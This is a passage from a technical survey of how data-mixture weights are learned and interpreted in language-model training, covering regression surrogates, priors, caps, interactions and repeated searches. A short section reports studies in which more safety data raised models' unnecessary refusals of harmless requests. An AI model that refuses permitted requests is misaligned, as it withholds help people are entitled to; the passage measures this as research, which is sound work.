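| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Benchmark results may provide little evidence about which r is right. Baniecki and colleagues divided a web corpus into 288 sources and pretrained 1-billion-parameter models with three values of r. The models scored 61.5%, 61.1% and 61.0% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. With 24 larger sources, the choice of r mattered more. At r = 0, nearly all the weight went to four topics and the model scored 54.3%, the same as with the prior mixture. At r = 1, four more topics received weight and the model scored 56.8%.

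### Priors and repetition caps

Many methods hold the weights close to the prior mixture, which makes them partly a record of dataset size. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the mixing method that they developed for pretraining Olmo 3. Their program minimizes the predicted loss plus a penalty,

λ Σ_i w_i log(w_i/q_i),

where q_i is the prior share of source i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting the same penalty from the score in the invented example, with λ = 1, gives A a weight of 0.90 if its prior share is 90%, 0.78 if it is 50%, and 0.57 if it is 10%. The usefulness of A's data is the same in all three cases.

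The strongest penalty that Chen, Murray and colleagues tried gave their 1-billion-parameter models the best results, although predictions from the small runs favored having no penalty. They attribute the mismatch to errors in the predictions and in the transfer from small models to large ones. A developer who wants a good model therefore has reason to stay near the prior, but doing so makes the weights harder to interpret.

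Caps on repetition also change the weights. If A has only enough data for 60% of the budget, B's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.40 because B has to fill the rest. The marginal values are then no longer equal, at 3.87 for A and 1.58 for B, so the developer would gain by collecting more of A.

Chen, Murray and colleagues saw this pattern with 24 topics of web text. As they relaxed the cap from two repetitions to no limit, the weight of software development rose steadily and the weight of literature fell. They conclude that literature got much of its weight under tight caps because more useful topics had run out.

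The simplest version of *LinMix*, with r = 0, depends even more on caps. It fills each source to its cap, in order of their coefficients, until the budget runs out. In the experiment with 24 sources, the cap was about six times a source's prior share, so a filled topic with 3% of the corpus would get about 18% of the mixture, and one with 6% would get about 36%. The coefficients determine which sources the method fills, but the weights of those sources depend only on their size.

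### Redundant sources

Two similar sources can replace each other, so an optimizer may have no reason to prefer either. Suppose the developer divides A into two equally good halves, A1 and A2, each large enough to fill A's whole share of the budget. The score is now

V = 2(3√(a1 + a2) + √b),

and any split with a1 + a2 = 0.9 is optimal. The weights could be 0.9 for A1 and zero for A2, or the reverse, or 0.45 each. Removing A1 costs nothing because A2 can take its place, even if A1 had 90% of the mixture. Removing both costs 4.32.

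The penalties described earlier would determine how A's share is split between A1 and A2 without adding any information about the data. An entropy term would favor equal weights for the two, and a penalty toward the prior mixture would divide A's share in proportion to their sizes.

A method that treats every source as independent also goes wrong when A is divided into two named datasets, A1 and A2. It would use the formula 2(3√a1 + 3√a2 + √b), which gives A1 and A2 weights of 0.47 each and B a weight of 0.05. B's weight is then about half what it was before the division, although the data are the same.

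### Interactions between sources

Sources can also make each other more useful. Suppose the score in the example has an extra term, 4√(ab), which is zero unless the model trains on both sources. B's best weight then rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and its removal effect rises from 0.32 to 1.95. A model trained on B alone still scores 2. There is no single correct way to divide the extra term between A and B, because neither source produces it alone.

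*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to train a 30-billion-parameter model to operate software tools. The researchers had 13,824 demonstrations from existing software systems, 8,026 from single synthetic environments and 8,545 from combinations of synthetic environments. The table shows the scores before and after adding the data from existing systems.

| Other data in the mixture | τ²-bench | BFCL | MCP-Atlas |
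|---|---|---|---|
| Single environments | 82.0 → 79.4 | 54.5 → 57.6 | 29.2 → 31.5 |
| Single and combined environments | 82.9 → 85.1 | 55.6 → 60.6 | 50.6 → 52.8 |

On τ²-bench, which tests retail and telecom tasks, the same demonstrations lowered the score when mixed with one set of other data and raised it when mixed with the second set. On MCP-Atlas, they had almost the same effect with both sets. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues caution that the mixtures differ in size as well as composition, so the table cannot isolate the effect of changing a source's share. Some of the differences may also be noise, since 2.2 points on MCP-Atlas is two of its 89 tasks.

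In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) looked for interactions between kinds of pretraining data. They collected the scores of 52 open models on 11 benchmarks and fitted a formula with a term for each pair among eight kinds of data. Each term is limited by whichever kind is scarcer and is zero if either is absent. The largest estimates were for code with science and code with math, and the estimates for some other pairs were negative.

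Hamidieh and colleagues describe these estimates as associations because they come from observing existing models, not from experiments that changed the mixtures. On HumanEval, the estimated benefit of math data was almost three times that of code data, even though HumanEval tests programming. The controlled comparisons they list include models without code and models without both math and code, but none that lack only math, so the effect of math is hard to separate from the effect of whatever usually accompanies it.

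### The choice of objective

A weight also depends on the goal. In a larger pretraining experiment, Baniecki and colleagues combined web text, math and 15 programming languages into 40 sources, then used one set of 512 small runs to choose mixtures for three benchmarks. Their method lowered the weights of math and code for HellaSwag, raised those of programming languages and software topics for MBPP, and raised those of math and science for GSM8K. The goal can also shift weights in a surprising direction. In SFT, Li and colleagues used a purely medical objective and got a mixture of mostly general data.

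How much the weights change with the goal depends on the method. A RegMix-style surrogate gave similar mixtures for all three benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on its GSM8K mixture solved 13.5% of the problems, compared with 21.4% for the prior mixture and 33.7% for *LinMix*. Similar weights for different goals may therefore mean that the surrogate failed to detect how the sources' effects differ between goals, rather than that the same sources help with every goal.

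#### Behaviors outside the objective

A weight tuned for average benchmark scores doesn't measure a dataset's effect on behaviors that the average leaves out. Suppose B contains examples of refusing harmful requests, and the model also refuses 40b percent of harmless ones. At the optimum, b is 0.10 and the model refuses 4% of harmless requests. Raising b to 0.15 lowers the score V by only 0.3% but raises those refusals to 6%. This can happen because the datasets' marginal values are equal at the optimum only for V.

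*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes safety SFT for a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model. The developers added many more examples of refusing harmful requests but kept the amount of general data fixed, so the general data's share fell from about 49% to 10.6%. The rate of unnecessary refusals nearly doubled on a small test of 34 prompts. Because the share fell without any general data being removed, it cannot show whether the increase came from less practice at helping or more practice at refusing.

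The developers then varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%. Unnecessary refusals fell as this share rose to 50%, then increased at 60%. Safety held up to a share of about 30% and declined from 40% onward. If the increase at 60% is real, adding slightly more general data can either reduce or increase unnecessary refusals, depending on how much the mixture already contains.

More safety data does not always make a model safer. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers mixed safety data into GSM8K fine-tuning for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Safety improvements generally came with more unnecessary refusals, but in some cases a larger share of safety data made harmful requests more likely to succeed. The researchers suggest that noisy examples or narrow coverage may be responsible. Determining how a dataset affects refusals therefore requires measuring them at several mixtures.

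### When weights rank sources by effect

Weights can be a good guide to how the sources rank under fairly strict conditions. The sources must contribute separately, with returns of the same shape and positive coefficients. There must be no penalty toward a prior and no source at its cap, and the optimizer must reach the best mixture. For r above 0, each weight is then proportional to β_i^(1/r), so a larger weight means a larger coefficient.

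The removal effects have the same order as the weights. At r = 0.5, the best achievable score is 2√(Σ_i β_i²), or 2√10 ≈ 6.32 in the example. Removing a source deletes its term from the sum, so removing the source with the largest coefficient, and therefore the largest weight, lowers this score the most. The ratios between removal effects still differ from the ratios between weights, as in the example.

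The three-source SFT experiment of Li and colleagues comes fairly close to these conditions, because the fitted returns have nearly the same shape for all three sources. Instruction following has the largest weight, and it was also the source that helped most when its data was tripled. Tripling it lowered perplexity on instruction-following text more than tripling math or code data lowered perplexity on math or code text, and it also improved predictions of math and code text.

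The order can reverse when the model learns from one source much faster than from another. Suppose A still contributes 6√a, but B contributes 10(1 − e^(−100b)), which is close to its maximum after a few percent of the budget. The best weights are about 0.94 for A and 0.06 for B. Removing A and filling the budget with B lowers the total by 5.8 points, while removing B and filling the budget with A lowers it by 9.8. A small dataset that teaches a response format or a simple refusal rule could plausibly have a curve like B's.

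#### What a zero weight can show

If a source's weight is exactly zero at the optimum, adding a little of its data would help the objective no more than adding data from sources whose weights can still increase. Otherwise, shifting some weight to it would improve the score. This is useful when deciding whether to buy or clean more of a dataset, because the source would have to improve, or the rest of the mixture change, before it got a positive weight.

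A source can get a weight of zero without being harmful or useless. A2 can have a weight of zero while A1 serves the same purpose. When returns do not diminish, a good source can also get zero because another is slightly better. In an example from Baniecki and colleagues, the coefficients are 2, 1 and −3, and no caps are binding. The first source gets all the weight, and the second gets none despite its positive coefficient.

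A zero weight in *LinMix* is more informative when returns diminish (r above 0). Every source with a positive coefficient then gets some weight and all others get none, provided that the positive sources can fill the budget without all reaching their caps. However, Baniecki and colleagues first subtract the average coefficient from each one, so a negative coefficient means only that a source is worse than average. In the invented example, this would turn the coefficients 3 and 1 into 1 and −1. B would get no weight, although adding it to A raises the best score from 6 to 6.32.

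## Measuring each dataset's effect from runs on many mixtures

The training runs used to choose a mixture can also show how each dataset affects a model's behavior. A RegMix-style search trains many small models on known mixtures. A team that keeps these models can measure a behavior in all of them, such as how often they refuse harmless requests, and regress it on the mixture weights. *LinMix*, published by Baniecki and colleagues in October 2026, builds on this idea but tests it only in pretraining.

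The regression predicts an outcome y as

y = Σ_i β_i w_i,

where β_i is the source coefficient, the slope for source i. The formula needs no separate constant. Because the weights sum to one, adding a constant to y is the same as adding it to every coefficient.

Suppose a fit for the rate of unnecessary refusals, in percent, gives coefficients of 12 for safety data, 4 for math and 2 for chat. A mixture with 20% safety, 30% math and 50% chat has a predicted rate of 4.6%. Moving a tenth of the mixture from chat to safety raises the predicted rate by 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1 point, and moving it from math to safety raises it by 0.8 points. The effect of more safety data depends on what it replaces, so the differences between coefficients matter more than their individual values. The coefficient of 12 is the predicted rate for a model trained only on safety data, which may be far from any mixture in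 the experiment.

The same coefficients give an estimate for removing a source. If source i has weight w_i and the other sources grow in proportion to fill the gap, the outcome changes by

w_i(β_rest − β_i),

where β_rest is the weighted average coefficient of the other sources. In the example, β_rest is 2.75, so removing the safety data would lower the refusal rate by 1.85 points.

### When the outcome is linear in the weights

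Baniecki and colleagues derive the linear formula from an assumption about single examples. Suppose each example s changes the outcome by a fixed amount e_s, whatever else the model trains on. A run uses n examples, of which n·w_i come from source i, drawn at random without repeats from the M_i examples it holds. Each example in source i then has a probability of n·w_i/M_i of being in the run. Adding up the expected effects gives

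Σ_i (n·w_i/M_i) Σ_{s in i} e_s = Σ_i w_i·n·μ_i,

where μ_i is the average effect of the examples in source i. The expected outcome is therefore linear in the mixture, and the coefficient β_i is n·μ_i, the average effect of an example multiplied by the size of the run.

For instance, if a run has 100,000 examples and the average math example adds 0.0003 points to a score, the coefficient for math is 30. If the average chat example adds 0.0001 points, the coefficient for chat is 10. Replacing 10,000 chat examples, a tenth of the run, with math examples adds 2 points.

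Two runs with the same mixture still give different results, because they draw different examples and training itself is random. Sources whose examples vary a lot in usefulness add more of this noise.

The strong assumption of fixed effects rules out diminishing returns, although a straight line can still be a good approximation over a limited range of weights. It also rules out repeated examples, which is a problem in SFT. A run as long as the whole of Tülu 3 could avoid repeats only by using the prior mixture, because giving any dataset more weight would mean repeating its examples. Experiments that vary the weights on such a collection therefore have to use much shorter runs, and their coefficients may not hold at full length.

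### Datamodels, Shapley values and Banzhaf values

A datamodel predicts a trained model's output from the list of examples in its training set. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each test image, they fitted a linear function with one coefficient per training image. Using these functions, they found that for half the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images was enough to cause a misclassification.

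*LinMix* fits the same kind of function with sources in place of examples, and the two are identical if every example counts as its own source. As *DsDm* (2024) points out, regression recovers the true linear coefficients given enough runs, but the runs take a lot of compute. Grouping examples into sources reduces the number of runs needed, because a collection with 19 sources has 19 coefficients instead of hundreds of thousands.

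Shapley and Banzhaf values measure contributions by adding sources to sets of other sources. Let V(S) be the score of a model trained on a set S of sources. Adding source i changes the score by V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S). Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, describe the Shapley value as a classic measure from game theory of what individuals contribute to a group, which researchers later applied to training data. It averages the change over every order in which the sources could be added. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*, write it for K whole datasets by giving each set S of other datasets the weight

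|S|!(K − |S| − 1)!/K!.

The Banzhaf value gives every set of the other sources the same weight, 1/2^(K−1). Suppose three sources together raise a score by 12 points, but any one or two of them do nothing. Each source then makes a difference only when added to the set of the other two. That set has a weight of 1/3 in the Shapley value and 1/4 in the Banzhaf value, so each source gets 4 points under Shapley and 3 under Banzhaf. Banzhaf values, unlike Shapley values, may not add up to the total gain, but *Data Banzhaf* (2022) finds that the Banzhaf value is the most robust of a family of such measures when training results are noisy.

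If the sources have additive effects, adding a given source always changes the score by the same amount, so its Shapley value, Banzhaf value and regression slope are equal. Even when the effects are not additive, the Banzhaf values are the slopes of the best linear fit to the scores of all possible subsets of sources.

However, adding a source to a set also makes the training set larger, whereas a mixture has a fixed total size. If two chat datasets are equally good, both have positive Banzhaf values because more chat data helps. But moving budget from one to the other changes nothing, so their source coefficients are equal. Baniecki and colleagues point out that someone choosing a mixture wants to know the effect of moving budget between sources.

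### Why mixtures near the prior say little

The accuracy of the coefficients depends on which mixtures the runs use. Let Π be a table with one row per run and one column per source, containing the weights. If the results of different runs have independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared errors of the coefficients add up to

σ²·tr((ΠᵀΠ)^(−1)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. This total is large when some combination of weights barely changes from run to run.

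With only two sources, A and B, the formula gives a standard error of σ/(√m·s) for β_A − β_B, where m is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of A's share. Suppose σ is 1 point and there are 100 runs. If A's share varies by 2 percentage points around the prior, the standard error is 5 points, and even a large difference between the sources could be noise. If it varies by 20 percentage points, the standard error is 0.5 points. The narrower design would need 100 times as many runs to reach the same standard error.

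Dirichlet sampling can produce widely spread mixtures, as RegMix's lower settings do. But if the developer also caps each source to avoid repeating data in the final run, most of those lopsided mixtures exceed a cap. With 288 sources and the usual settings, almost no sampled mixture stayed within the caps, so Baniecki and colleagues had to raise the concentration parameter from RegMix's range of 0.1–5 to a range of 40–4,000. For a source with an average weight of 1%, the standard deviation of the weight is then 1.6 percentage points at 40 and 0.16 at 4,000.

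### Sampling at the corners

*LinMix* instead draws mixtures at the corners of the region the caps allow. It puts the sources in random order and fills each to its cap until the budget runs out. The next run uses the same order in reverse, so sources absent from one run tend to appear in the other.

Suppose five equal sources have caps of 40%. If the random order is C, A, E, B, D, the first run has 40% C, 40% A and 20% E. The reverse order gives 40% D, 40% B and 20% E. In each run, every source except the last one added is either at its cap or absent, so the mixtures vary as much as the caps allow.

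Without caps, the corners are single sources. Each run then trains on one source, and a source's coefficient is the average result of the runs on it. No other choice of mixtures gives a smaller total error, which statisticians who study experimental design have known for decades. Baniecki and colleagues prove a similar result for equal caps, showing that no design within the caps provides more information in expectation. They leave unequal caps, which are normal in practice, to future work.

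Caps increase the total error even with the best design. If each of K sources can have at most κ times its prior share, a run has to include about K/κ of them, and the error grows by a factor of about K/(κ − 1). For 288 sources capped at 5.63 times their prior shares, that factor is about 62.

Because of the caps, each source appears in roughly one of every κ runs, so its coefficient is its average effect over mixtures that lack most of the other sources. Its effect could be different in a final mixture that includes every source.

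### How well corner sampling worked

For the 24 web topics, Baniecki and colleagues trained 512 models with 30 million parameters under each sampling method, and every surrogate fitted well under both. For the 288 sources, each a combination of topic and format, they trained 1,024 models with 60 million parameters under each method. With tuned Dirichlet sampling, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results on held-out mixtures was at most 0.39 for any surrogate. Surrogates fitted to half of the corner-sampled runs did better than those fitted to all the Dirichlet runs.

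This comparison somewhat favors corner sampling, because each method was tested on ranking its own kind of mixture. HellaSwag results varied only one-fifth as much among the Dirichlet mixtures, which made them harder to rank.

In another test with 288 sources, a linear fit to 1,024 runs of a 30-million-parameter model ranked the results of models with 60 and 100 million parameters. The rank correlation was at least 0.95 with corner sampling and at most 0.42 with Dirichlet sampling. The larger models used the same mixtures as the small ones, so the test shows that the effects carry over to larger models but does not cover new mixtures.

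The table shows the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models trained on the recommended mixtures. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Mixture | ARC, 24 sources | ARC, 288 sources | HellaSwag, 24 sources | HellaSwag, 288 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 43.7 | 43.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| RegMix | 49.6 | 44.9 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Olmix | 48.6 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| *LinMix* | 51.0 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 |

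Each score comes from a single training run, so the small differences between methods with 24 sources may be noise. *LinMix* has a larger lead with 288 sources. On ARC, its lead grew because the other methods got worse, while *LinMix* did no better than with 24 sources. On HellaSwag, *LinMix* itself improved with the finer division.

Most of the HellaSwag gain also came without corner sampling. When Baniecki and colleagues fitted their linear model to the Dirichlet runs and filled the best sources to their caps, accuracy reached 59.7%. Corner sampling added 1.8 points, bringing the total gain over the prior mixture to 7.4 points. A noisy estimate of which sources are above average can evidently be enough to choose a good mixture.

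Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the individual coefficients are accurate. A direct test would change one source's share in a larger run and compare the result with the coefficients' prediction.

Training 1,024 models with 60 million parameters takes about 700 GPU-hours, roughly three times as much as one of the 1-billion-parameter runs. This is easier to justify when the target model is larger. Baniecki and colleagues estimate that training 512 of the smallest proxies would add 4% to the compute needed to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens.

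### Pairwise effects

Statisticians have studied mixtures since long before language models, for example to find out how the proportions of ingredients affect the taste of food. In 1958, Henry Scheffé proposed polynomials designed for proportions that sum to one. The first-order Scheffé polynomial is the linear formula above. The second-order one adds a term for every pair of sources:

y = Σ_i β_i w_i + Σ_{i<j} β_ij w_i w_j.

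With 19 sources there are 19 × 18/2 = 171 pairs, so the second-order formula has 19 + 171 = 190 terms. Measuring the interactions between sources requires runs that combine them, because every product w_i w_j is zero in a run on a single source.

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, fitted a linear formula and a second-order formula, which adds pairwise terms, to the 512 pretraining runs that Liu and colleagues made for RegMix. The pairwise terms improved the fit far more than chance would explain. On RegMix's 64 large-model test mixtures, the rank correlation was 0.88 for the linear formula and 0.98 for a second-order formula without the weakest terms, about as high as LightGBM's.

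The four largest pairwise terms combined Pile-CC, the web source, with arXiv papers, biomedical articles, court opinions and program code. All four lowered the loss. Mao and Du conclude that these sources complement web text, and that much of web text's value comes from such combinations.

Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. Because the weights sum to one, the square of a weight can be rewritten as

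w_1² = w_1 − Σ_{j≠1} w_1 w_j.

If the loss falls steeply with the first bit of source 1 and then levels off, a quadratic approximation has a positive w_1² term. In a Scheffé polynomial, this appears as a negative interaction between source 1 and every other source, together with a higher first-order coefficient for source 1. Mao and Du found negative interactions between Pile-CC and most other sources, and only a moderate first-order coefficient for Pile-CC. The objective in the RegMix runs was the loss on Pile-CC text, so Pile-CC data would naturally have large but diminishing returns. We can't distinguish these diminishing returns from true complementarity using the fit.

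The first-order coefficients also need careful interpretation. The Enron emails had the most favorable one, but they are one of the smallest sources in the Pile. They can have made up a large share of the mixture in only a few runs, so their coefficient relies heavily on extrapolation.

#### What interactions do to a linear fit

A linear fit does not ignore interactions but averages over them. Suppose each source is either present or absent, independently and with probability p, and source i has an effect a_i on its own plus an extra effect h_ij when source j is also present. Its regression slope is then

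a_i + p·Σ_j h_ij.

In the tool-use experiments of Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, demonstrations from existing software lowered the τ²-bench score by 2.6 points without the combined environments and raised it by 2.2 points with them. If half the runs had included the combined environments, the slope would be −0.2, which would wrongly suggest that the demonstrations hardly matter in either case.

In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) prove a more general version of this result. They also show that when interactions are negligible, the slopes match influence functions, which use the inverse-Hessian formula from bilevel optimization. In a simple classification experiment, estimates from both methods correlated at 0.97 or higher with the results of removing examples and retraining.

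When sources interact, they replace the linear formula with one that, like a Gaussian process, assumes that similar sets of sources give similar results. Across several kinds of task, its estimates had a 25% higher correlation with the results of actually removing a source than estimates from linear fits and influence functions did. Such a formula can estimate the effect of removing a source from a particular set, but it doesn't give each source a single effect that applies to every set.

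### One set of runs for many behaviors

The least-squares coefficients are (ΠᵀΠ)^(−1)Πᵀy, and everything before y depends only on the mixtures. To study another behavior, a researcher only has to test the saved models for it and replace y with the new results. Ilyas and colleagues used one set of classifiers to fit a separate datamodel for each of 60,000 images. The *LinMix* mixtures for HellaSwag, MBPP and GSM8K also came from a single set of runs.

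A team could also measure each dataset's effect on refusals, toxicity or flattery, even if nobody thought of these behaviors when the runs began. It would have to keep the trained models, because old benchmark scores don't measure a new behavior.

The behavior must also vary among the models, or the regression has no variation to explain. A continuous measurement often helps. Ilyas and colleagues measured the classifier's margin between the right answer and the best wrong one, rather than whether it was right, and *LinMix* uses the loss on benchmark answers. For refusals, the probability the model assigns to a refusal would probably work better than a count of refusals.

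Studying many behaviors also produces false positives. With 19 sources and 20 behaviors, there are 380 coefficients, and about 19 of them would pass an ordinary 5% significance test even if no source had any effect.

### Evidence from fine-tuning

Siboni and Rostami (2026) ran the closest test in SFT in *A helps B while B hurts A*. They used a language model to turn 88 neuroscience papers into eight types of task, including definitions, multi-hop questions (which combine several facts) and critiques of research methods. Each run trained on 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen types, and they tested the model on a type it had not trained on. Their regression uses whether each type was present instead of its weight. Because the total number of examples is fixed, the regression again identifies only differences between types, so they report the effect of replacing an average type with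 each one.

On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points, while training on definitions raised it by 5.3. Training on multi-hop questions, however, lowered performance on definitions by 1.2 points. A similarity score between two datasets could not show this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

Siboni and Rostami recorded predictions before training the models used to test them. In eight comparisons between an equal mixture of all available types and a mixture chosen by the regression, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for predicting no change. For multi-hop questions, the chosen mixture, which left out critiques and two other types, raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 22% to 34%. Adding pairwise terms improved predictions for both models on the neuroscience papers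 but not on a second, smaller collection of cancer research abstracts.

The effects were similar across models. Estimates from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.76 to 0.92 with those from the largest model. Estimates from the cancer abstracts agreed much less with the others, at 0.28 to 0.55, though this collection also had far fewer test questions.

The effects Siboni and Rostami measured may partly reflect the style of the answers. A program marked open answers as correct if they were similar enough to a reference answer written by a language model. When they compared only single-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others vanished or reversed. Every run also split the data equally among its sources, so the results don't show how an effect grows with a source's share.

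This still differs from a collection like Tülu 3, whose datasets vary in content, length and quality as well as in task. Siboni and Rostami did not measure refusals or other safety behaviors. They describe an experiment by Jung and Jung (2026) on every subset of five instruction tasks. The best number of tasks grew with the data budget, so coefficients from short runs may change in longer ones.

There seems to be no comparable test for DPO, but one result from AutoMixAlign casts doubt on a linear formula. Such a formula implies that a model trained on two sources should score between the models trained on each source alone. The DPO model trained on both helpfulness and coding data scored lower than the model trained on either one. The single-source models trained for fewer steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, but it is a reason to check for interactions between datasets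 before trusting linear coefficients in DPO.

### How many runs Tülu 3 would need

Past experiments suggest a rough rule of three or four runs per coefficient. *LinMix* used 1,024 runs for 288 coefficients, and the second-order fit to the RegMix data used 512 runs for 153. With seven candidate sources, Siboni and Rostami found that 24 randomly chosen runs were enough to select mixtures almost as good as those from their full set of runs. At 3.4 runs per coefficient, a linear fit for the 19 datasets of Tülu 3 would need about 65 runs, and adding all 171 pairs of datasets would raise that to about 650.

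Theory gives similar orders of magnitude. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, prove that the number of runs for a linear fit over k sources needs to grow only as k·log²(k), and they say that a fit with pairwise terms needs on the order of k² runs. For 19 sources, these expressions are about 165 and 361, but the theory does not specify the constant factors.

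The error formula shows what precision to expect. Suppose each run trains on five of the 19 datasets in equal shares, and repeating a run changes a benchmark score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 100 runs, the estimated effect of moving a tenth of the budget from one dataset to another has a standard error of

0.1 × 1.5 × √(2 × 19 × 18/(100 × 2.8)) ≈ 0.23 points,

where 2.8 is κ − 1 for caps of 19/5 = 3.8 times an equal share. To reach the same precision for just one such move by direct comparison, a team would have to train 82 models with each of the two mixtures. The regression covers all 171 pairs of datasets with 100 runs, but only if the effects are close to linear.

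If each run took as long as the average SFT run of Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 100 runs would take about 2,900 hours on an A100 processor and 650 would take about 19,000. Smaller models or shorter runs would reduce these times. Very small datasets would still be a problem, because giving one of them a fifth of a run means repeating its examples many times. A team could merge these datasets into larger sources, but then it couldn't tell their effects apart.

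A team may also be able to skip some of the runs. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) aims to estimate results for many subsets of sources without fine-tuning on each, and Zhang and colleagues use gradients to do something similar. Their approximation was typically within about 2% of the true model outputs. The effect of one dataset among 19 can easily be smaller than that, so a team would still need some real runs to check the estimates.

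## Tests of whether learned weights repeat and recover known answers

If a learned weight reflects something real about a dataset, a second search on the same data should give roughly the same weight. When researchers already know the best mixture, the search should also find it.

### Do repeated searches find the same weights?

In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported learned SFT weights in unusual detail. They reran the ten-source math experiment that Pan and colleagues designed for ScaleBiO, and compared ScaleBiO with two other gradient methods. The single-copy method computes the derivative of the validation loss from one copy of the model. Their own method, HG-MS, trains several slightly different copies at each step and computes the derivative from the copy with the lowest validation loss.

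Masiha and colleagues started every search from equal weights and looked for weights that would lower the loss on GSM8K questions. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on 20,000 examples drawn with the learned weights. The table shows the source with the largest weight after each search, with the model's GSM8K score in parentheses.

| Search time | ScaleBiO | Single copy | HG-MS |
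|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Magicoder 0.848 (66.19) | GPT4-LLM-Cleaned 0.565 (61.41) | MathInstruct 0.993 (68.61) |
| 9 hours | MathInstruct 0.996 (75.74) | MathInstruct 0.996 (68.46) | DART-Math 0.940 (82.03) |
| 15 hours | Magicoder 0.980 (70.66) | MathInstruct 1.000 (70.05) | DART-Math 0.828 (81.96) |
| 21 hours | Magicoder 0.978 (69.96) | MathInstruct 0.992 (69.73) | DART-Math 0.830 (81.98) |

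ScaleBiO gave Magicoder, a programming dataset, most of the weight after three hours, almost none after nine, and nearly all after 15. Whether the dataset looks essential or useless therefore depends on when the search stopped.

Near-zero weights were also unreliable. After nine hours, ScaleBiO had given DART-Math a weight of at most 0.001, yet a mixture with 94% DART-Math scored six points higher than ScaleBiO's mixture.

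The table also allows an unplanned check of how well scores repeat, because five of the searches ended with at least 99% MathInstruct and so produced final training sets with almost the same composition. Their GSM8K scores still ranged from 68.46 to 75.74, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Having only 1,319 test questions explains about 1.3 points of that deviation. The rest must come from which examples the program drew or from other differences between the runs.

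The three mixtures dominated by DART-Math scored about 82 each, far above these five, so their advantage is probably real. But when HG-MS used eight copies instead of four, the learned mixture was 76% DART-Math and 19% Magicoder, and the model scored only 66.19. All these runs used the same random seed, so they don't show how much the weights would change if only the seed changed.

The rerun's weights also differ from those in the original experiment. Pan and colleagues' search with Qwen2 gave the datasets nearly equal weights, with MathInstruct highest at 0.132. The nine-hour rerun gave MathInstruct 0.996. The original validation data covered math, code and science, while the rerun used only GSM8K. The rerun also trained LoRA adapters and used different learning rates, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

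How closely learned weights match across model families depends on the task. In the 18-source chat experiment, Pan and colleagues found that the learned mixture was 98.6% Airoboros for GPT-NeoX-20B and 62.7% ShareGPT4 for Yi-34B, while the mixtures for Llama 3 and Qwen2 favored other sources. In their math experiment, MathInstruct had the largest weight for all three families, but never more than 13.2%.

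They report that weights differ much less within a model family. For example, WildChat received a weight of 0.711 in both the 8-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. However, the 13-billion version is unofficial and probably an enlarged copy of a smaller model, which would make the agreement less surprising.

Learned weights also change with the choice of reward and the data budget, although regression coefficients carried over fairly well between proxy sizes.

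### Do learned mixtures reliably beat equal sampling?

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learned weights, even if they vary, consistently produce better models in pretraining. It compared DoReMi, DoGE and other existing methods with equal sampling, using models with 160 million parameters trained on six combinations of sources such as code, books and scientific papers. Each existing method did worse than equal sampling on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity.

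To find out why, they showed that the methods all assume similar formulas for how the mixture affects the loss. For methods that adjust the weights during training, the loss on source i falls in the next round by an amount proportional to

Σ_j A_ij w_j,

where A_ij is how much training on source j helps with source i. When Chen, Hu and colleagues fitted such formulas to real runs, they explained about 97% of the variation in loss. The methods went wrong in the values they used for A. DoReMi, for example, sets A_ij to zero whenever i and j differ, which assumes that no source helps with any other. The further a method's values were from the fitted ones, the worse it tended to do compared with equal sampling.

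The paper's own method, Aioli, estimates A from losses during the run. It beat equal sampling on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 points. The objective was the equally weighted average loss over the same sources, which makes equal sampling a natural choice, and a narrower goal would leave more room to improve on it.

Later results are still mixed. In SFT, DynamixSFT consistently beat proportional sampling, while older scheduling methods sometimes did worse.

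*DataFlex-RL* (2026) reports a test with more seeds, but at a different training stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The test used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with math, logic and science prompts as the sources. Each adaptive run was paired with a run that used the same seed and a fixed, equal mixture. Over 12 seeds, the fixed mixture averaged 49.00 and the three adaptive methods averaged 49.16, 49.46 and 49.61. The proportions did change during the adaptive runs, according to the training logs, but the 95% confidence interval for every gain included zero.

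The interval for the best of the three ran from −0.02 to 1.25 points, so a real gain of about one point is still possible. Its width implies that the difference between two matched runs has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, so a study with one run per method could easily find a one-point gain where none exists. A team would need more than 20 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.6 points.

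### How a flat optimum leaves the weights to chance

A mixture search has a flat optimum when many mixtures near the best one give almost the same result. Which of them scores best then depends largely on noise.

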